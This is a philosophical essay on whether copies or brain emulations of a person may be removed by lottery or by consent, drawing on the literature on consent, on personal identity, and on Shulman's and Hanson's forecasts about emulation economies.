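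*Treating Broome Fairly* quotes Broome's view that equal treatment can be perfectly fair even if nobody gets anything. On that view, ten women who starve on 6 units each would have no complaint about fairness, so the case for drawing lots must also appeal to the good of saving seven. In *Kamm on fairness* (1998), Broome argues that tossing a coin is the only fair way to choose between saving one person and saving five, but that we should save the five anyway because the greater good overrides fairness. This leaves open how much good is needed to override fairness. Five lives against one may be enough, but it doesn't follow that 3.5 units of work a day are enough against four.

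### Who should go?

Suppose the women on 60 units agree that three of them must be removed. If they cared only about the bridge, they would keep the best builders and could choose among equally good ones in any way. Jon Elster says he might similarly toss a coin at a fork in the road while looking for his way out of a forest. He doesn't have to be fair to the roads. If the women also care about their own lives, the method needs to be fair, and an equal lottery is not the only candidate.

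One way is to keep the most useful copy. Suppose only Copy 4 can repair the water pump, and everyone will die if it fails. Exempting her is like Baldwin's exception for the sailors who work the boat. It lowers every other woman's chance of survival from 70% to 67%, but they would all accept that to keep the pump running. But if Copy 4 is merely the fastest at drawing bridges, the others could live without her drawings. Her speed may give them a reason to keep her, but they don't seem to owe her a place because of it. And if rare skills earned a place, each copy would have a reason not to teach hers to the others.

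Another rule is to keep the copies who have diverged most, since the world loses least when the person removed closely resembles a survivor. If Copies 3 and 5 have lived almost the same life since Sunday, one of them could be removed. The rule doesn't determine which, so those two would have to draw lots. The rule also puts them at higher risk than Copy 7, who learned Portuguese, although either would lose as many years of life as she would.

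Asking for volunteers avoids these comparisons. If three women freely give up their places, nobody has to kill an unwilling person. But copies who have lived apart may differ in generosity, and the most generous are the most likely to volunteer. If the group has to shrink every winter, only the women least willing to give anything up will eventually remain.

The last possibility is to leave the choice to whoever acts first. Holmes's lawyers came close to this when they claimed every man on the boat could make law "with his own right hand". A defender might call it a natural lottery, since copies made that morning are equally strong and quick, and it may be pure luck whose room is nearest the knives. Saunders (2008), in *The equality of lotteries*, argues that a lottery we construct can be preferable to a natural one if we suspect the natural one is biased. The copies might well suspect bias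 if a clinic chose their rooms. Even if the rooms were assigned fairly, the rule would give every copy a reason to strike first, and more than three might die.

### Does the original come first?

Suppose the scanner left Ruth's old body unharmed, and the woman who wakes in it is Copy 1. Should she get a place without entering the draw?

She might say that she is Ruth and the others are not. She would be right under some theories of personal identity, but the other nine could still be people with as much to lose as she has. We don't think that having existed for longer gives a woman a stronger claim than her baby to a place in a lifeboat.

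Copy 1 has a better argument if the food belonged to Ruth. If she alone is Ruth, it is now hers, and an owner doesn't usually have to draw lots for her own food. But then she is also the only one who chose to create nine people who depend on that food. Baldwin thought that sailors who take charge of passengers must put the passengers' safety before their own. By similar reasoning, Copy 1 might have to put the other nine first. She could reply that they all remember making the decision and are responsible for it. But that would make them Ruth's successors as much as she is, with an equal claim to the food.

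Before the doors open, the women wouldn't disagree about this rule, because none of them knows whether she is in the old body. Each has a 1 in 10 chance of being the original, who is safe, and a 9 in 10 chance of being one of the others, who compete for six places. Her chance of survival is 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 6/9, or 70%, the same as in an equal lottery. A rule that saves the women in rooms 1 to 7 also gives her a 70% chance, so we can't use the ex ante argument to decide which of these rules is best.

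The methods differ in what we could tell the losers afterwards. If Copy 1 is safe, Copy 9 might ask why her body's history should lower her chance of being kept by three percentage points, to 67%. "Because you came out of the machine" doesn't seem to be an answer. Other facts about the original might matter more. If Copy 1 had spent the past year bringing up Anna while the others were in storage, that would be a reason to spare Copy 1, but it would be an equally good reason to spare Copy 6 if she had done it.

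### When every copy gives the same answer

Synchronised copies can't select only some of themselves by volunteering. Suppose the clinic tells the women in all ten rooms at once, before the doors open, that there is food for seven, and asks for three volunteers. Because the women are still in the same state, either all ten will volunteer or none will, even if they all want exactly three to go. If the copies were emulations, a coin-tossing program in each one's mind wouldn't help, because every program would produce the same toss.

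The copies could each use a separate physical source of randomness, like the dice Hofstadter recommended to his twenty players. If each of the ten copies independently has a 30% chance of being removed, three will be removed on average. But there is a 38% chance that fewer than three are removed, and if the remaining copies then share 60 units of food equally, they all starve.

An outside label, such as a room number, avoids this. If each woman knows her number, they can follow the rule that the women in rooms 8, 9 and 10 are removed, which leaves exactly seven. The clinic could also make a single draw for all ten by putting three marked slips and seven blank ones in a hat and pushing one under each door. Reading out three random room numbers over a loudspeaker would work only if the women knew which rooms they were in.

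As far as copy 9 knew, she had an equal chance whether the clinic chose by room or by drawing slips from a hat. But if the clinic assigned the rooms before it copied anyone, the woman in room 9 was always going to lose, whereas with the hat she could have drawn a blank slip. She may find that a better answer to her complaint, although it wouldn't help her to survive.

The clinic might prefer to avoid complaints by drawing three room numbers itself and killing those women in their sleep, since none of them would learn that she had lost. But Richard Parker was too weak to resist when he was killed in the boat, and the court didn't treat that as permission. If the clinic instead wakes the women and hands out the slips, the draw ends their synchrony, because three of them learn something about themselves that is false of the other seven. Those three may no longer want what all ten wanted a minute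 earlier.

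## Does an agreement made before copying bind the copies?

Suppose the three women who drew marked slips refuse to die. The clinic shows them a form Ruth signed on Sunday, permitting it to end some of her copies if food runs short. All three remember signing it. Each might answer that she has changed her mind, or that Ruth had no right to sign for her. Whether either answer works depends on whether consent can be withdrawn and whether Ruth's consent binds her copies.

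### What consent changes

Healey (2018), in *Consent, Rights, and Reasons for Action*, argues that valid consent cancels a duty owed to the person consenting. If I let you cut my hair, you no longer wrong me by touching it. My consent doesn't settle whether you should cut it, because you may also have duties to other people. In one example, a woman lets a man eat her salad, but he has promised a third person that he won't. Eating it would still wrong the person he promised, though it would no longer wrong the woman.

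The clinic may therefore wrong Anna by killing Copy 7, even if Copy 7 agrees to die. It could even wrong Copy 7, since we can owe one person several duties and be released from only some of them. A patient who agrees to either of two operations hasn't released her surgeon from the duty to choose the one more likely to help her. Many people also doubt that a person can cancel the duty others have not to kill her. If they are right, Ruth's form has no effect, so we will assume that a competent adult can cancel this duty. The clinic owes it to Copy 7, so normally only she can release the clinic from it. Healey allows exceptions, such as a parent who consents for a child.

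Consent must also be competent, informed and voluntary. A person with a gun to her head hasn't agreed freely, and a young child can't understand enough to agree to an operation. How much a person needs to know depends on the stakes. Sun (2025) points out in *Can Consent Be Irrevocable?* that you need to know more about an operation than about a haircut. Ruth did well by these standards. She was sober, nobody pressed her, and she had read the clinic's plan twice.

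Philosophers disagree about whether consent is a state of mind or an act of communication. Hurtig, in *Consent and Normativity*, defends the first view. In his example, you write to ask if you can stay at his house. He reads your letter on Monday, decides you are welcome and posts a reply, which you read on Wednesday. Hurtig thinks he consented on Monday and you only found out on Wednesday. He adds that a paralysed patient could consent to an operation without being able to tell anyone. Bolinger, in *Moral Risk and Communicating Consent*, thinks communication matters more than Hurtig allows, because other people need to be able to tell which permissions they have.

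Renzo (2022), in *Defective Normative Powers*, takes a position in between. He describes a father who sees on a security camera that his estranged son is about to take money from his car. The father decides to let him have it, so that the son won't be a thief. Renzo counts this as consent even though the son knows nothing about it. But he thinks full consent also requires the person who receives it to be sensitive to the giver's state of mind. Without that, something still needs to be put right, for example by an apology.

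Ruth both agreed and wrote it down, so she consented on Sunday under any of these views. The dispute matters more when one copy claims to know what another is thinking.

### Does Ruth's form cover Copy 7?

The clinic might argue as follows:

1. Ruth agreed on Sunday that the clinic could end some of her copies.
2. Copy 7 continues Ruth.
3. A person's own agreement binds her.
4. So Ruth's agreement binds Copy 7.

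The first premise is not clearly true, because Ruth may have pictured herself waking up as one of the survivors and agreed to the deaths of women she thought of as other people. To give the consent the clinic needs, she had to think of each of the ten as herself and agree to each one's death. What follows assumes that she did.

The second premise is true if continuing Ruth means having Relation R to her, since Copy 7 remembers Ruth's life and carries on her plans. But on the non-branching view, Ruth ceased to exist, and Copy 7 is a new person who has never agreed to anything. The clinic would then have to treat Ruth's signature like a parent's signature for a child. But a parent signs because her child can't yet decide, and Copy 7 could decide as well as Ruth could from the moment of waking.

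On other views, the premise is a matter of degree. Parfit found it plausible that a commitment weakens as the psychological connections to the person who made it weaken. If so, Ruth's form has almost its full force on Monday, and less after Copy 7 has spent a year among the ferrymen.

The third premise is true of promises but seems false of consent. In *Fickle consent*, Dougherty (2013) describes Alfred, who asks a friend to pierce his ear but loses his nerve on the day. The friend knows that Alfred always does this and later regrets backing out, but still may not pierce the ear. By contrast, if Alfred had promised to help the friend move house, he couldn't have got out of it just by changing his mind.

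So the clinic has a problem whether or not Copy 7 continues Ruth, because it needs her to have Ruth's consent without Ruth's power to withdraw it. If Copy 7 does continue Ruth, she can withdraw consent, just as Ruth could have on Monday morning if nobody had copied her. If she doesn't, the consent was never hers.

### Can consent be irrevocable?

Suppose Ruth expected this and wrote on the form that the clinic should ignore any copy who objects. Can she give up the power to withdraw?

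Dougherty doesn't think the value of autonomy answers this, because a man who acts on last week's decision is still governing himself. He instead compares two rules. Under one, a person's present refusal overrides her earlier consent if she is in a suitable state of mind; under the other, her first consent is final. The second rule would help people keep to their plans when they lose their nerve, and let others rely on them. But we sometimes agree to foolish things, and a mistake that gives someone lasting access to your body can be very serious. It is also easier to find out what someone wants now than what she meant earlier. Dougherty imagines a woman who invites a man home after several drinks and then no longer wants sex. If first consent were final, he could claim that he had taken her invitation to be unconditional.

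Part of this reasoning is weaker for copies. Ten women remember equally well what Ruth meant on Sunday, and there is a signed form, so nobody needs to guess. Allowing withdrawal could also hurt Ruth, since a clinic that can't rely on her agreement may refuse to copy her. But mistakes are more dangerous than in Dougherty's cases, because nobody can compensate Copy 7 afterwards. Dougherty makes an exception for some binding contracts, such as leases, where one side relies heavily on the agreement and the other has little to lose by keeping it, but Copy 7 would lose everything.

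Sun argues that consent to what others do to our bodies must always be revocable. She discusses a real case in which a woman named Jessica asked her boyfriend to push her off a cliff on a rope swing if she couldn't make herself jump. On the edge she told him repeatedly not to push her. He pushed her anyway, and she was glad afterwards. Sun thinks he wronged her, for two reasons:

- Jessica couldn't know enough about her future self. Sun compares this to agreeing now to wear a particular dress, unaltered, in a year's time. You may know everything about the dress, but you don't know what your body or your taste will be like.
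- Jessica's body is the point where her own experience meets the rest of the world. She must keep the ability to protect it, even if she is too frightened to choose well.

The second reason explains why more research wouldn't have helped, but it doesn't rule out every intervention that someone resists. Sun accepts that a family may commit a suicidal relative to hospital against her will, although they still have something to feel guilty about. The family does this to save her, but the clinic can't claim to be saving Copy 7.

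On Sun's view, Jessica's first agreement was valid until she withdrew it. Suppose a clinic kills Copy 7 on Monday before she first wakes, so that she never objects. If she continues Ruth, Ruth's consent is still in force, and the form may be enough. If she is a new person, nobody has asked her. So the second premise does matter for a copy who hasn't woken. But a clinic that hurries because it expects her to object denies her the chance to withdraw, which Sun thinks she must keep.

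### A day's work for two

A smaller case makes it easier to see what changes between the signature and the objection. Ruth has two days of drawings to finish by Monday night. She agrees that the clinic will make two copies and let both work all day. At eight in the evening it will toss a coin, send the winner home to Anna and painlessly kill the loser. Both copies finish their drawings. Copy 2 loses the toss and says she wants to live.

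Copy 2 hasn't learned anything new about the procedure. Ruth knew that someone would lose, and could have guessed that the loser would object. But on Sunday she couldn't have known that she would be Copy 2 rather than Copy 1, since she stood in the same relation to both. If we call someone a successor of Ruth or of a copy when that person will be alive on Tuesday and has Relation R to her, the chances are:

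| Who is deciding, and when | Chance that she has a successor |
| --- | --- |
| Ruth, on Sunday | 100% |
| Copy 2, at noon on Monday | 50% |
| Copy 2, after the toss | 0% |

Ruth was sure to have a successor whichever way the coin fell, so she may have felt that she was risking at most a lost day. At noon the same plan gives Copy 2 an even chance of dying, because Copy 1's survival doesn't give Copy 2 a successor. Ruth therefore never faced the risk that her form imposes on Copy 2. The clinic could have asked both women at noon to consent to that risk, though the loser could still have changed her mind at eight.

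She has also discovered how she feels about it. *Persons in Prospect* quotes a passage in which Parfit's traveller with the damaged heart makes a similar discovery. He had recently consoled a dying friend with the same thoughts that his replica now offers him, and he learns "how unconsoling these thoughts are." Parfit didn't conclude that the traveller was right to be so troubled. But someone who agrees to die because a copy will carry on should probably know that this thought may stop consoling them.

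Copy 2 would have enjoyed the benefit if she had won, so the winner might compare her to a gambler who won't pay. But a gambler owes money, and Sun accepts that we can give property away for good. If two men agree to shoot whoever loses a game of cards and the loser backs out, the winner may criticize him but may not shoot him.

Copy 2 could still owe Copy 1 something. Dougherty notes that Alfred could promise his friend not to withdraw his consent, and promise a penalty if he does, such as mowing his enemy's lawn for a year. If he withdrew it, the friend still couldn't pierce his ear, because breaking a promise to keep consenting isn't the same as consenting. Similarly, if such a promise passed from Ruth to Copy 2, it might require Copy 2 to give up her share of the flat without settling whether she lives.

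### A nobleman, a sailor and a patient

People already try to bind their later selves, and philosophers have argued about whether others should help them. Parfit describes a young Russian socialist who will inherit large estates in several years. He signs a document that will give the land to the peasants and can be revoked only with his wife's consent, and he makes her promise to refuse if he ever asks. In middle age he loses his ideals and asks for her consent. Parfit thinks she might reasonably feel bound to the young man she married, whom her husband has replaced, and that her husband can't release her from her promise on the young man's behalf.

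The clinic could likewise claim that it made its agreement with Ruth on Sunday, and that Copy 2 can't release it. But Copy 2 still has Ruth's ideals. Like Ruth the day before, she wants the bridge, loves Anna and is afraid of dying. Parfit also thought that someone of sound mind can usually release others from a commitment to him, whatever he said when they made it. If a general orders an attack at dawn and tells his troops to disregard any later order, they should still retreat when he tells them to.

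Beck (1989) argues in *Parfit and the Russians* that if the older Russian is too different a self to release his wife from her promise, he is also too different for the young man to have committed him. On that view, the young man gave away land that belonged to somebody else. Even a copy who had changed as much as the Russian could make this objection. If the clinic says that Copy 2 is no longer Ruth, it has to explain how Ruth could have committed Copy 2. Parfit himself held that it is wrong to treat one's future self in any way that it would be wrong to treat another person.

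A second comparison is with Ulysses, who had his crew tie him to the mast so that he could hear the Sirens without steering towards them. A Ulysses contract is an instruction to ignore what one says later. Most people think the crew should leave him tied up when he begs to be released, because the song has driven him mad. Dougherty also discusses Andy Egan's "Subtle Sirens", whose song leaves listeners rational but makes them want to go on listening. Dougherty thinks the crew must untie him in that case, though a conference audience voted 27 to 10 that the crew could keep him bound.

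Copy 2 is frightened because she correctly believes the clinic is about to kill her. This weakens a possible defence of the clinic, that terror has affected her as the song affected Ulysses. Dougherty allows that a surgeon may ignore a patient who agreed to an operation without anaesthetic and then begs him to stop. Sun disagrees, arguing that pain and fear are good reasons to withdraw consent. Copy 2 has a better case for withdrawing than Ulysses or the patient, because she will get nothing from being held to Ruth's plan, while Ulysses will recover and sail home and the patient will have had her operation.

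The clinic also can't rely on her being grateful afterwards. Chwang, in *A Defense of Subsequent Consent*, argues that later approval can take the place of consent. Even if he is right, Copy 2 won't be alive to approve. Copy 1 will probably be glad on Tuesday, but she can't approve the killing on Copy 2's behalf.

Advance medical directives, which are instructions for a time when a patient can no longer decide, are a closer parallel. In *Autonomy and the Demented Self* (1986), Dworkin argues that a competent person can refuse life-prolonging treatment in case she develops dementia, and that doctors should respect this even if she later pleads for treatment. He thinks autonomy lets people shape their whole lives by their own values, so it should let them decide how they are treated once they can no longer do so. In *Dworkin on Dementia* (1995), Dresser replies that doctors should sometimes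 disregard a directive that would hasten the death of someone who can still enjoy and take part in her life. In *Dementia, Disability, and Advance Medical Directives* (2018), she adds that we have moral and legal duties to protect the interests of people living with disabilities.

Although they disagree about dementia, both would presumably let Copy 2 live. Dworkin discusses a Jehovah's Witness who signs a document refusing blood transfusions even if he later begs for one. If he begs while competent, his plea is a fresh exercise of autonomy and the doctors should give him blood. If an accident has deranged him, and he would be appalled by the transfusion once he recovered, they should follow the document. Copy 2 has spent the day designing a bridge and understands exactly what will happen to her, so she is like the competent man. Dworkin also assumes that the healthy person and the patient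 with dementia are the same person. He admits that many of his arguments fail otherwise, and they would be hard to apply to Copy 2 because the person she was copied from has another living successor.

### "She is my duplicate, so I know she would agree"

Return to the ten copies, and suppose that Copy 3 wants to end Copy 7's life while she sleeps. She hasn't asked her, but she is sure what the answer would be, because she has asked herself. This could mean several things:

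- "If I woke Copy 7 and asked, she would say yes." This is a prediction of consent.
- "Copy 7 would agree if she were calm and knew all the facts." This is hypothetical consent.
- "I agree on Copy 7's behalf." This is proxy consent.
- "Copy 7 has agreed." This is actual consent.

Copy 7's predicted answer can differ from what she would hypothetically consent to. She might say yes only because someone has misled her about the food, or refuse although she would agree after a good night's sleep. Hypothetical consent is most useful when a patient is unconscious and needs help at once. A surgeon who stops her bleeding may reasonably say that she would have wanted it. Copy 3's case is different because Copy 7 is in no danger except from Copy 3.

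Proxy consent requires authority as well as knowledge. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Informed Consent* entry explains that authority may pass to a proxy or an advance directive when a patient lacks the capacity to decide. Copy 7 is only asleep, so she can be woken and asked. If she were in a coma, Copy 3 might be an excellent guide to which treatments she would want, perhaps better than her husband. But Copy 3 also stands to gain a share of her food. On Dworkin's account, a patient who can no longer exercise autonomy still has a right to decisions in her own best interests, and freeing up food for Copy 3 would not serve Copy 7's interests.

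Suppose that a machine which is never wrong predicts that Copy 7 would say yes. Copy 3 now knows that Copy 7 would consent, but Copy 7 hasn't consented yet. If the machine predicted that Copy 7 would promise a charity £100 if asked, she wouldn't owe the charity £100 before anyone had asked. Similarly, a prediction that she would cancel Copy 3's duty not to kill her doesn't cancel it.

Sun gives an example in which correctly predicting that someone will welcome an act isn't enough to justify it. A patient agrees to an operation on his broken nose but refuses any cosmetic work. His surgeon, who is very good at predicting who will be pleased, does the cosmetic work anyway. The patient loves his new nose, but Sun thinks the surgeon has seriously wronged him. The surgeon's act is worse than Copy 3's in one respect, because the patient had refused, whereas Copy 7 hasn't said anything. But both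 the surgeon and Copy 3 treat an opinion about what someone wants as if it were that person's permission.

Bolinger helps to explain why knowing someone's wishes isn't enough. She imagines a world without consent, where a surgeon may operate on a patient whenever the patient really wants the operation. Arnold asks Beth to operate on him. If she does, and he was insincere or mistaken about what he wants, she seriously wrongs him. His assurances make this less likely, but she still bears the risk and might reasonably refuse. In a world with consent, Arnold could take on the risk himself by consenting. Copy 3's prediction is like Arnold's assurances, except that it doesn't even come from the person whose life is at stake.

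An infallible prediction of Copy 7's consent would be a good reason to think that killing her doesn't go against her wishes, and it may make the act less bad. But it also removes Copy 3's best excuse for not asking, since she could wake Copy 7 and have her permission within a minute. If Copy 3 would rather not wake her, perhaps she isn't as certain as she says.

Copy 3 has reason to doubt her prediction if she and her sibling have diverged. She is imagining being chosen while knowing that she hasn't been, just as Copy 1 might have told herself after the toss that she would have accepted losing. Even if Copy 3's predictions are right 95% of the time, when she relies on them to remove three siblings there is about a 14% chance that at least one would have refused, assuming the errors are independent. They may not be, because Copy 3 has the same motive for believing that each of them agrees.

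### When all ten agree at once

Copy 3 has a much better reply before the doors open, when the ten women are still synchronised. If she sincerely decides at seven o'clock that the clinic may end her life, the nine other women make the same decision at the same moment. She doesn't have to work out what Copy 7 would say, because Copy 7 has herself agreed.

That may be enough if consent is a state of mind. Hurtig suggests that we can sometimes know a person's state of mind without her communicating it, and a synchronised copy can know her siblings' states of mind by attending to her own. It could also be enough for Renzo, if the clinic is sensitive to what the women have decided and would stop if they decided otherwise. If consent requires communication, the clinic can ask over a loudspeaker and wait for ten women to say yes.

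Each woman must agree, however, that the clinic may kill her if it chooses her. If Copy 3 thinks only "the others may die", so does everyone else. The clinic then has ten women's permission to kill other people, but none of them has released it from its duty to her.

The agreement also lasts only until someone withdraws. Once the clinic tells Copy 7 that it has chosen her, she knows something the others don't, and she may refuse. The clinic could avoid this by killing her without warning. If all ten have agreed to that as well, Copy 7 may go on agreeing until the moment she dies. I think this is the best case for removing a copy by consent, so long as nobody designed the women to say yes. Unlike relying on Ruth's form, it rests on consent that Copy 7 gives herself, as an adult who is awake.

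It also doesn't depend on Copy 3 having any authority over Copy 7. Copy 3's decision is only evidence of Copy 7's, though it is extremely good evidence. If a cold draught woke Copy 7 a minute early and she has had second thoughts, Copy 3's willingness doesn't give the clinic permission to touch Copy 7.

Copy 3 could hardly use this kind of consent to kill another copy herself. If she sets off to do it while all ten are synchronised, the other nine set off to do the same. If only she sets off, the copies are no longer synchronised, and she has to ask for consent.

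## Is consent valid if the copy was made or chosen to give it?

The clinic may have known for months that the ten women would say yes over the loudspeaker. Suppose that before scanning anybody, it asked a thousand engineers whether a copy of them would accept a painless death at the end of a day's work. Only Leon said yes, and he was sincere, because he believes that he lives on in any copy of himself. The clinic scans only Leon and makes 10,000 copies of him to do the work. Every copy consents to die in the evening, although almost nobody else would.

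All the clinic's workers agreed, but this is no evidence that the terms are decent. If each candidate has a 1 in 1,000 chance of accepting, a clinic that asks 1,000 people has a 63% chance of finding at least one who does, and a clinic that asks 10,000 is almost certain to. With enough candidates, it could find someone who would accept much worse terms.

A wide search also turns up people who say yes by mistake. If 1% of the 999 unwilling engineers had misunderstood the question and said yes, the clinic would have got about ten mistaken answers along with Leon's sincere one. If it had then picked one of the eleven at random, it would probably have made 10,000 copies of somebody who never meant to agree.

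### How willing copies could crowd out the rest

Leon's clinic went looking for him, but Shulman argued that copies who accept deletion could become the majority even if nobody cared about their willingness for its own sake, because their owners could use them in ways other copies would resist.

The simplest approach is to start every task with a fresh copy. People work much better at some hours than at others, and don't work at all while they sleep. Someone running an emulation could save its state regularly, find the moment when it was working best, and start a copy from that moment whenever a short task came in. The copy would do the task and then end, freeing its computing power for the next one. Shulman thought this might multiply output severalfold on tasks that take less than an hour. For a longer job, one copy could first learn the background, and the owner could start later copies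 from that point.

An owner could also teach thousands or millions of copies of one emulation by different methods, use the best performers as templates for the next generation, and delete the others. She could try software changes that mimic drugs or brain surgery. Shulman expected most of these changes to leave the copies impaired or mentally ill, but a few might help, and the gains would build up over the generations.

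Deletion would also keep the copies loyal. Copy 7 came to prefer a harbour to a bridge after a year among the ferrymen. A copy who agrees to end after a short time never changes that much, and her replacement starts again with the original values. The owner could run any number of copies this way without their goals diverging.

These advantages would matter most once wages had fallen. Because copying is cheap, people would go on making emulations until an emulation earned only about what its computing power cost. Even a slightly more productive line of copies could then outbid the others for computing power, and copies who insisted on surviving couldn't afford to keep running. The change could be fast. As an invented example, suppose one emulation in a thousand is willing at first, and the willing ones leave 10% more copies per generation than the unwilling. About half the population is willing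 after 73 generations, and all but one in a thousand are after 145. If a generation lasts a day, that takes less than five months.

Shulman calls a group of related emulations a superorganism if its members are ready to sacrifice themselves for aims they share. They needn't all think about survival as Leon does. He suggests that a soldier who would die for her country might do so a hundred million times if other copies could take up her projects. He also doubts that one country's laws could stop such groups from spreading, since a country that allowed them might quickly become much richer and stronger than one that didn't.

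Even a selfish ancestor has a reason to make her copies less selfish. In Shulman's example, A creates B and C and cares equally about both. She will probably get more of what she wants if B and C also care equally about each other. The egoist who was about to be copied had the same reason to change his copies' values in advance.

But equal concern makes B willing to die only if others gain at least as much as B loses. If the clinic ends Copy 7 and uses her food to start a fresh copy of Ruth, the new woman gets the days that Copy 7 loses. A copy who cared equally about both might agree, although she would have to care about a sibling who doesn't exist yet. If the clinic instead cuts the pool from ten to six, four lives end and none begin. Total output rises by 3.5 units a day, so copies with equal concern would accept this only if each death counted for less than 0.88 units, the same limit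 as in the lottery. So Shulman's point about A, B and C is a better argument for replacing copies than for shrinking the pool.

### Hanson's contracts and short-lived workers

Robin Hanson replied to Shulman in *Shulman On Superorgs*, a post on his blog Overcoming Bias. He agreed that shared values make cooperation easier, but thought Shulman had overestimated the benefit and underestimated the drawbacks. Copies who stay in different jobs adapt to them, and there may be no easy way to merge what they have learned into one mind. An owner who keeps resetting all the copies to the same saved state loses those adaptations.

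Hanson also thought that property, contracts and trade could provide most of the gains Shulman expected from devotion. Farmers have long faced starvation if their land didn't feed them, and more efficient farmers have often displaced them, without any of them belonging to a superorganism. Emulations could go further by agreeing, before a copy exists, that it will start with certain resources and that its life will end when it can no longer pay for itself. Hanson expected some selection for people who accept such deals peacefully, but much less than a superorganism would need.

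This is probably right about how much devotion an economy needs, but the contract has the same weakness as Ruth's form, because the ancestor signs it and not the copy who later runs out of money. If the copy has changed her mind by then, somebody has to enforce the contract against her will. An employer who wants to avoid that still has a reason to prefer Leon.

Hanson (2016), in *The Age of Em*, describes an economy of short-lived copies called spurs. An emulation makes a spur at the start of a working day, and the spur ends or retires by the end of that day. Spurs would do most of the work, and many of their tasks would take about an hour as they experience it. They would cut costs by a factor of two or three, but nobody would keep what they had learned. Hanson expects emulations to think of a spur that ends as a part of themselves they choose not to remember, rather than as someone who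 has died.

He is predicting what emulations will believe, and they might believe it even if it were false. In his scenario, most wages go to the thousand most productive clans, where a clan is all the copies of one person. If spurs make work much cheaper, people who can't bear to end are unlikely to found one of those clans. There might then be hardly any emulations who object to ending, but only because the people who would have objected left so few copies.

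Hanson's spurs can also retire instead of ending, which makes it easier to respect a refusal. An emulation's hardware cost is roughly proportional to its speed, so a retired copy that runs very slowly costs very little. Suppose one machine starts a new spur every hour, and each retires to a thousandth of its working speed. After 1,000 hours, or about six weeks, the retired copies together use as much computing power as the one at work. An employer could afford this for a while but not forever, unless it switched some of them off and stored them.

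The economist Bryan Caplan thinks employers would treat emulations much worse. Writing for Econlib in 2016, he argued that they could choose docile people to copy, make a few dozen trial copies of each, and use life-or-death incentives to find out how well that person can work. They could then threaten all the other copies with terrible pain if they did any worse. Hanson's *Caplan Audits Age of Em*, on Overcoming Bias, quotes Caplan as saying that the whole analysis depends on who gets emulated, and that no standard theory predicts this.

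Hanson replied in Overcoming Bias' *Caplan Debate Status* that he found no reason to think all emulations would be slaves, or too docile to have human personalities. He also didn't think their docility mattered much for most of his book, but it matters a good deal for consent. If Caplan is right, a copy may say yes only because it fears torture, which would not be valid consent. The consent of Hanson's spurs is harder to judge, because nobody threatens them and they mean what they say.

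### Safeguards for minds that say yes

In their list of proposals on digital minds, Bostrom and Shulman suggest that if an AI is capable of informed consent, nobody should use it for work without its consent. They add that consent isn't a reliable safeguard, even for minds as capable as a human adult. Somebody may have engineered the consent, or an unusually compliant individual may meet employers' demand for such workers by copying itself into a huge exploited underclass. Leon could easily become the second case. They don't think it is generally wrong to design a mind to have particular motives, but they would avoid creating one likely to be miserable, even if it would approve of its own creation.

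They also worry about changes that a mind can't regret. If Copy 3 lets the clinic remove her fear of death, she may see no reason to want it back, however bad the decision was. One safeguard they suggest is to let earlier saved states of a mind observe the effects of a change, and then approve or veto it. The clinic could wake Ruth as she was on Sunday, let her spend an afternoon with the fearless Copy 3, and ask whether she wants to become like that.

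This would catch some bad changes, but the woman who wakes to do the review is another copy of Ruth. She still fears death, and the clinic must either support her afterwards or end her life. The review also wouldn't help in Leon's case, because the clinic never changed him, and any earlier version of him who held the same view of survival would approve.

Another of Bostrom and Shulman's recommendations could help Leon's copies more. They would store enough information about the most advanced current AI systems to reconstruct them later, and they suggest that it may be reasonable to spend about 0.1% of the cost of running a system on this. If the clinic stored each copy of Leon as he was in the evening and his consent turned out to rest on a mistake, somebody could restart him.

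Zack Davis objects in *Comment on “Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society”* that rules about consent and rights carry over assumptions about humans. We developed these ideas among people and other animals, who evolved drives to survive and reproduce and therefore resent serving a master. Bostrom and Shulman's rules treat the maker of a digital mind rather like a king whose power needs limits. Davis thinks the maker is more like the environment in which a species evolves, because the maker selects what the mind will consent to and even what would count as abusing it. He thinks this changes the maker's obligations and probably makes them greater.

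Davis imagines a political campaign that trains programs to argue for its candidate on social media. The candidate loses, but the programs keep arguing. If they have interests, taking them offline might be as bad for them as being unable to breathe is for us. Nobody made them work without their consent, since campaigning is all they want to do. The problem is that their makers gave them a wish that nobody now wants fulfilled. By similar reasoning, it might be cruel to spare a mind that was trained from scratch to long for deletion.

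Someone who appears to be one of the list's two authors replied that the list was the outline of an abandoned book. He granted that analogies with humans probably work poorly here, but thought reasoning from first principles might be just as error-prone.

Davis's criticism is strongest for minds that never had human drives. Ruth's copies have those drives because the machine copied a human brain, so rules that suit humans should suit the copies fairly well. The rules would suit them less well if the clinic began to edit the copies, and if an edited copy no longer minded dying, the clinic might have caused that.

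### "Every value has a cause"

A defender of Leon's clinic can point out that nobody chooses their values from nothing. Ruth is afraid of dying because her ancestors who feared death lived long enough to have children. She loves bridges because an uncle once took her to see one. If consent were invalid whenever something had caused the values behind it, nobody could give valid consent to anything.

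We also respect people whose upbringing or training has made them ready to die. Armies train recruits to risk their lives, and we honour the soldiers who do. If a mother would give her life for her child, her genes and childhood made her willing, but it would be insulting to tell her that the wish isn't really hers. Leon's view of survival came from books and long arguments with friends, and it seems to be his own in the same way.

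The opposing view is that people can't justify a practice by the consent of those it harms if they produced that consent themselves and profit from it. Bradley and Saad (2025), in *AI Alignment Versus AI Ethical Treatment*, develop this with the story of Emma, an emulation that a company builds from the brain scans of thousands of volunteers. The company tests her, deletes some copies of her and alters others, until she has the values it wants. It might then defend its treatment of her by getting her to consent. They raise several difficulties:

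- Emma can't consent in advance to the process that produces her consent. They call this a start-up problem.
- Her consent must be informed, but the company deceives her constantly in order to test her.
- The treatment would ordinarily do her serious harm and is mainly for the benefit of others. The company therefore needs stronger evidence that she consents, just as a hospital needs more from someone who offers a kidney to a stranger than from a patient having a routine operation.
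- Her mind keeps changing, so her consent at one stage doesn't show that she consents at another.

Leon avoids the start-up problem because he was willing before the clinic met him. The clinic can also tell him the truth, and a copy who lasts only a day has little time to change. But the clinic needs strong evidence that he meant what he said, since a search among so many unwilling people could easily turn up more mistaken answers than sincere ones.

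Suppose the clinic has only Ruth and wants her to be as willing to die as Leon. It could use Shulman's method of training, make a thousand copies of her, give each a different month of experiences, and keep the one who ends the month ready to die. That copy's consent might be sincere, but the other 999 would not be ready to die. If the clinic deletes them, it kills 999 people without their consent to obtain one who consents, and her consent can't make those killings right.

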